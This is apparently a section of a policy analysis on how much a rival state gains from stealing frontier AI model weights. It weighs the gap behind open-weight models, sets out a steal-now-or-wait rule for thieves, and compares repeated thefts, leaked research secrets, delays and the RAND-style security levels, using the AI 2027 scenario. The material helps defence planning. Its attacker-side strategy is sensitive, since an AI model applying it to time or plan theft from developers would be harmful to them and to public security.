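Banerjee doubted that another government would pay much for stolen weights while free models were nearly as good, and the weights' value to the thief is doubtful for the same reason. On this marginal-value argument, stolen weights are worth only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one, and only until a free model matches the stolen one. In early 2026 that difference averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

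Many users would hardly notice that difference. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An investor quoted in the same article predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. That is a guess by someone with a financial interest, and the remaining 5% could include the work that matters most to a government, such as weapons research. Still, the prediction suggests that a thief would gain little commercially from having a frontier model.

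The argument depends heavily on how far the free models lag behind the best closed ones. Banerjee supposed "a couple of months". Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, says in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been six to 18 months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The table applies the simple model to these lags, assuming that set-up takes one month and progress is 1.2 points a month.

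| Estimate of the open-weight lag | Lag (months) | Window of use (months) | Gain (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee's supposition | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | 4 | 3 | 5.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 | 7 to 9 | 29 to 49 |
| Interconnects | 6 to 18 | 5 to 17 | 15 to 173 |

A theft is barely worthwhile under Banerjee's lag but worth at least 49 times as much under the private-test lag. Private tests better indicate what a thief would gain, because developers cannot train on their questions.

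Lambert also expects the gap to grow. He thinks many of the most impressive recent improvements in frontier models do not show up on public benchmarks. If so, published lags understate what stolen weights would add.

The lag may also be short only because Chinese developers can distil American models. Lambert thinks distillation helps quality only "a bit", but an estimate cited by 80,000 Hours suggests that it closes half the gap. If so, the marginal-value argument holds only as long as American companies fail to stop distillation.

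Distillation and free downloads cannot replace a model that its developer has not released, such as Mythos Preview. A thief with lasting access could also renew its advantage by stealing each new model, so no single stolen copy would need to stay valuable for long.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Because capabilities spread quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include licences to build models and bans on open weights, but not a company's ordinary security against theft. Like Toner, they argue that falling training costs make such limits increasingly hard to enforce, and they add that the necessary knowledge is already widespread.

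They think restrictions would also make a theft more damaging. If a country's safety depends on only a few companies having a capability, a single stolen copy removes the protection. They therefore count the theft of weights, along with the sudden release of a powerful open-weight model, among the shocks that societies should prepare to absorb. They call the ability to absorb such shocks resilience, and it includes stricter screening of synthetic biology orders, better email filters and payments to researchers who find flaws in the software that hospitals and schools use.

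Kapoor and Narayanan developed this position in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of AI's effect on jobs but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match frontier models within months, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. They accept that checking models before release could give defenders useful time, but they object to relying on such delays in place of better defences.

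Gradualists' main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unexpected inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders still benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the software they were testing. The precedent fits AI models that find flaws, but it fits Mythos Preview less well because that model stands out for building working attacks, which fuzzers do not do.

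Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can do harm without waiting for a whole organisation to adopt a new tool. They apply the diffusion argument to jobs and growth, and judge misuse by whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. So a gradualist who dismisses every kind of theft because diffusion is slow goes further than they do.

Slow diffusion may even help the thief. A hacking team could use a stolen model at once, while thousands of hospitals, schools and small utilities would need money and staff to test and repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such organisations will be at real risk. They also admit that the US government has a poor record on the legislation, funding and coordination needed for resilience.

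### What has happened in 2026

The economic evidence so far fits the gradualist view. Thompson and his critics agree that American growth has been average, unemployment has been below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. These national figures could hide rapid change in a few occupations, but they show no sign that a few months' lead in AI has transformed an economy.

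Evidence from cybersecurity supports both sides. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. By August, a free Chinese model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Gradualists predict this kind of fading, and it came sooner than Amodei's range implied. But most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software were still unpatched in September, so someone who had stolen the model would still have had targets.

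Events inside AI companies are harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research and development within six months. AI researchers already know the tools, and much of their work is code that they can test quickly, so they avoid many of the delays that slow hospitals and carmakers. A rival's laboratory could probably put a stolen model to work almost as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would produce a sudden jump, partly because new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. If they are wrong, a thief could gain a lasting advantage long before AI had spread through either country's economy.

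## When would a thief strike, and what does delaying a theft achieve?

A theft may alert the developer, which would then tighten its security. A thief that expects only one good chance therefore has to choose which model to steal. Waiting could yield a stronger model than stealing now, but the developer may have closed the way in by then.

### Steal now or wait?

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders must decide in mid-2026 whether to steal OpenBrain's Agent-1 or wait for a better model and risk the company's security becoming too good. Their intelligence agencies think they can take the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Russia tries at the same time and fails, because it waited too long and put too little effort into infiltrating the right places.

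In the story, waiting is better because the later model is much more useful for research. Dean's companion forecast implies that in mid-2026 Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 1.65 times, while DeepCent's own models speed up its research about 1.3 times. Stealing Agent-1 would add about 0.3 to DeepCent's speed-up at most. Agent-2 gives a speed-up of 3 when DeepCent's own models give about 1.5, so stealing it adds up to 1.5, roughly five times as much. If both models stayed useful for equally long, waiting would be better as long as the later theft was more than about a fifth as likely to succeed as the earlier one.

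Hackers face a similar choice whenever they find a secret way into a system. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for undisclosed software flaws, which a government may lose if it uses them. The model relies on two properties, which the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains. Stealth is a method's ability to stay undiscovered if the attacker uses it, and persistence is its ability to stay undiscovered if the attacker does not.

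The same idea can be applied to stolen weights. Let S be the probability that the thief still has a way in after stealing a model, and P the probability that it still has one after waiting. Let v be the value of a theft today and V the value of the next opportunity. A thief that strikes today expects v + SV, and one that waits expects PV, so it should strike now if

v > (P − S)V

Suppose a thief that waits has a 90% chance of stealing the next model (P), while one that steals today's model first has a 10% chance of also stealing the next (S). The thief should then wait unless today's model is worth more than 80% of the next one. If the developer is improving its security quickly and P is only 30%, that threshold falls to 20%. A thief that can steal without being noticed should strike immediately, because the theft doesn't reduce its chance of stealing the next model.

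Under this rule, waiting makes sense only for a thief that expects later models to be worth more. If AI's value to the thief grows slowly, as gradualists expect, the thief should steal what it can now. A government that expects AGI soon has more reason to hold back. A period without thefts would therefore not show that the developers' security was working.

Nobody knows how likely a developer or its government would be to notice a theft. In January 2025, Dean asked ten participants in a session on forecasting AI security how likely the US government would be to find out within a month if a foreign state stole American weights in 2027. Their average answer was 47%. Dean assumed in his forecast that the government would find out in that time, because he expected officials to be watching more closely by 2027. In the story, a monitoring system detects the unusual transfer and the company tells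 the White House.

If the theft were discovered, the thief would lose more than its access. In the AI 2027 scenario, the US president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, a fictional Chinese AI company. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, but both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

A thief also needs to know about models before their release. In the story, few American officials know what Agent-2 can do, but Chinese spies inside OpenBrain do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from about 2025, warns that in reality, too, Chinese hackers who target unreleased models could know more about American AI than American national security leaders do.

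### One theft or many?

A thief with continuing access does not have to choose when to strike. The table shows what it would gain in a year of use if it always copied the newest model and switched to each copy once it was ready. As in the earlier example, the lag is 6.5 months, set-up takes one month and progress is 1.2 points a month.

| Thefts | Gain over a year (point-months) |
|---|---|
| One | 18 |
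| One every six months | 36 |
| One every three months | 58 |
| One every month | 72 |

Stealing the weights every month is worth four times as much as stealing them once, but only 25% more than stealing them every three months. A developer that discovers the first theft and prevents the rest therefore avoids most of the damage a persistent thief could do, even if it cannot recover the first copy.

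China steals OpenBrain's weights only once in *AI 2027*. One of its writers later said online that the choice to include only one theft had been a toss-up, and that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was also very plausible. The writers left out a second theft mainly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make it harder and slower, and because China was only two to three months behind by then and would gain too little to make it worthwhile.

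The second reason is weaker than it looks, because research in the story is moving so fast by August 2027 that a two-month gap holds more progress than six months did before the theft. With a lag of 2.5 months and one month of set-up, the simple model gives a gain of only 1.4 point-months, about 7% of the gain from the first example, but a second theft could have been very valuable if China had managed it quickly.

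Time is the bigger obstacle to a second theft. After the first, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. A rival two to three months behind could build an equally capable model in that time.

A reader who commented on drafts of the scenario disagreed with its outcome and thought China would probably have stolen much of a later model as well. The reader had also become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data. Research on compression may shorten the time needed to transfer a model.

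### A steady flow of secrets

Algorithmic secrets are far smaller than weights. Dean considers a thief who gets one kilobyte a month, about a paragraph of text, out of the ten most valuable kilobytes a company's researchers produced that month. He compares this with two terabytes a month for weights and calls the difference roughly a million times, but his figures imply about two billion.

Research secrets are also harder to guard than weights, which sit on servers in data centres. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its research ideas in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory. In his forecast, about 2,000 people have such access by the end of 2026, and 20 of them are passing information to China. The company then restricts access to 200 people by August 2027 and 100 by December, when no spies remain. It can do so in this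 forecast only because AI has taken over most of the research.

In the simple model, a steady flow of secrets shortens the rival's lag. If the lag fell from 6.5 months to four, stealing the weights of any one model would gain the rival 5.4 point-months instead of 18. A country that already gets the secrets therefore has less reason to steal the weights, while a developer that protected its secrets but not its weights would make the weights more attractive to steal.

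In the story, Chinese agencies constantly steal secrets before the theft of the weights, but the secrets alone leave DeepCent about six months behind.

### Why a late theft is worth little

A developer that cannot prevent a theft may still be able to delay it. With the earlier lag of 6.5 months and one month of set-up, a theft on the day the developer finishes the model gives the rival 5.5 months of use. A theft three months later gives it 2.5 months, which is 45% of the time. But the advantage is also smaller when use begins, so the total gain falls to about a fifth:

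(2.5 / 5.5)² ≈ 21%

These figures come from applying the simple model to an illustrative case, not from published estimates. The table extends the calculation to other lags, each with one month of set-up, and shows the share of the full gain that remains after a delay.

| Delay after the model is finished | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6.5 months | Lag of 9.5 months | Lag of 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
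| 1 month | 44% | 67% | 78% | 84% |
| 2 months | 11% | 40% | 58% | 69% |
| 3 months | 0 | 21% | 42% | 56% |
| 4 months | 0 | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 9% | 25% |

Delaying a theft works best against a rival that is close behind. If the rival is 6.5 months behind, a four-month delay is nearly as good as preventing the theft. The same delay is much less effective if the lag is longer. The lag would grow to 9.5 months if the developer kept the model to itself for three months before release, or to 13 months if American companies stopped distillation. The first month of delay removes more of the rival's gain from the theft than any later month.

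The calculation assumes that the thief ends up with an old model. This is true if the transfer is slow, because the model ages while the thief is still copying it. But a thief who takes three extra months to break in and then quickly copies the newest model gets just as large an advantage, only later. If AI research is accelerating, that newer model may be worth more. Limits on how fast data can leave a data centre therefore reduce the value of a theft in a way that stronger defences against break-ins may not.

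A delay also protects less against uses that depend on a capability threshold, because a model that has only just passed the threshold stays equally useful until the window closes. In that case, a three-month delay leaves 45% of the value instead of 21%. A thief planning a single irreversible attack might need only a few weeks with the model.

### Dean's security levels

Dean's definition of security includes delay. He starts from RAND's five levels, each defined by a more capable kind of attacker, and separates the protection of weights from that of secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months. The last column gives his forecast for the fictional OpenBrain.

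| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | When OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Before December 2024 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | By December 2024 |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | By December 2026 |
| 4 | State hackers on an ordinary operation | Up to $10 million | By August 2027 |
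| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | By December 2027 |

Dean judged in April 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 and Google might be at level 3.

How much two months of resistance achieves depends on the lag. A thief that needed just over two months would still get 40% of the full gain with a lag of 6.5 months, but only 11% with a lag of four. Recent estimates of the lag include both 6.5 months and about four. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Mozilla put the gap between closed American models and open-weight ones at just over four months in September 2026.

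A 95% chance of stopping each attempted theft is also less reassuring over a longer period. If a state tried once every two months and each attempt were independent, the developer would have a 26% chance of losing a model within a year and a 46% chance within two. Ryan Greenblatt's standard, an 80% to 90% chance of preventing theft over two years, is considerably stricter.

Dean expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to move a developer from level 3 to level 5, almost twice the present Chinese lag. A government that began only after discovering a theft would therefore reach level 5 months after the rival would have matched the stolen model on its own. Every model finished in the meantime would be exposed too.

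The mismatch is worse if research accelerates. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's research speed-up rises from 2 times in December 2026 to 1,000 times in December 2027, so the strongest protection arrives only at the end of the period when a theft would matter most. People who expect AGI soon conclude that developers must start work on security at least a year before they have a model worth that much protection. A gradualist may see the same 12 months as an expensive effort to protect something that loses its value in half the time.

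The 12-month estimate is uncertain. The ten participants in the January 2025 session estimated a 33% chance that the US government would urgently raise security to level 5 within six months of discovering a Chinese theft, and Dean settled on a year. At an earlier workshop, he and his colleagues asked 27 people whether level 5 would take less than six months if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with more than $100 billion to spend. Fifteen disagreed and six agreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help. These groups were small, and people who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried than other specialists.

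### What recent proposals assume

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in the online journal Just Security on 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The case for this depends on who would bear the losses from a theft. If a stolen model mainly lost the company some customers, the company could decide for itself how much protection to buy. If a rival state could use the model to speed up its research or attack American networks, most of the loss would fall on people the company does not answer to. A few months of exclusive use might be enough to cause that kind of loss, so the case does not depend on stolen weights staying valuable for years.

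The Cipher Brief article assumes that theft brings a more lasting gain. It puts the Chinese lag at seven to ten months and warns that stolen unreleased models could help China achieve long-term technological parity, but it does not estimate how long a stolen model would stay useful. In the simple model, lasting parity would require repeated thefts or a stolen model that greatly accelerated the rival's research.

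The article also describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones. This would ease a shortage of chips, because smaller models need less computing power to run.

Other proposals would change the lag itself. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. If American companies published models close to the frontier, a thief would have less to gain, but every other rival could download more capable models.

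*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, lists policies to prepare for automated AI research. One is to extend the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks" and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. A longer lead would also make the weights more worth stealing, as would stopping distillation.
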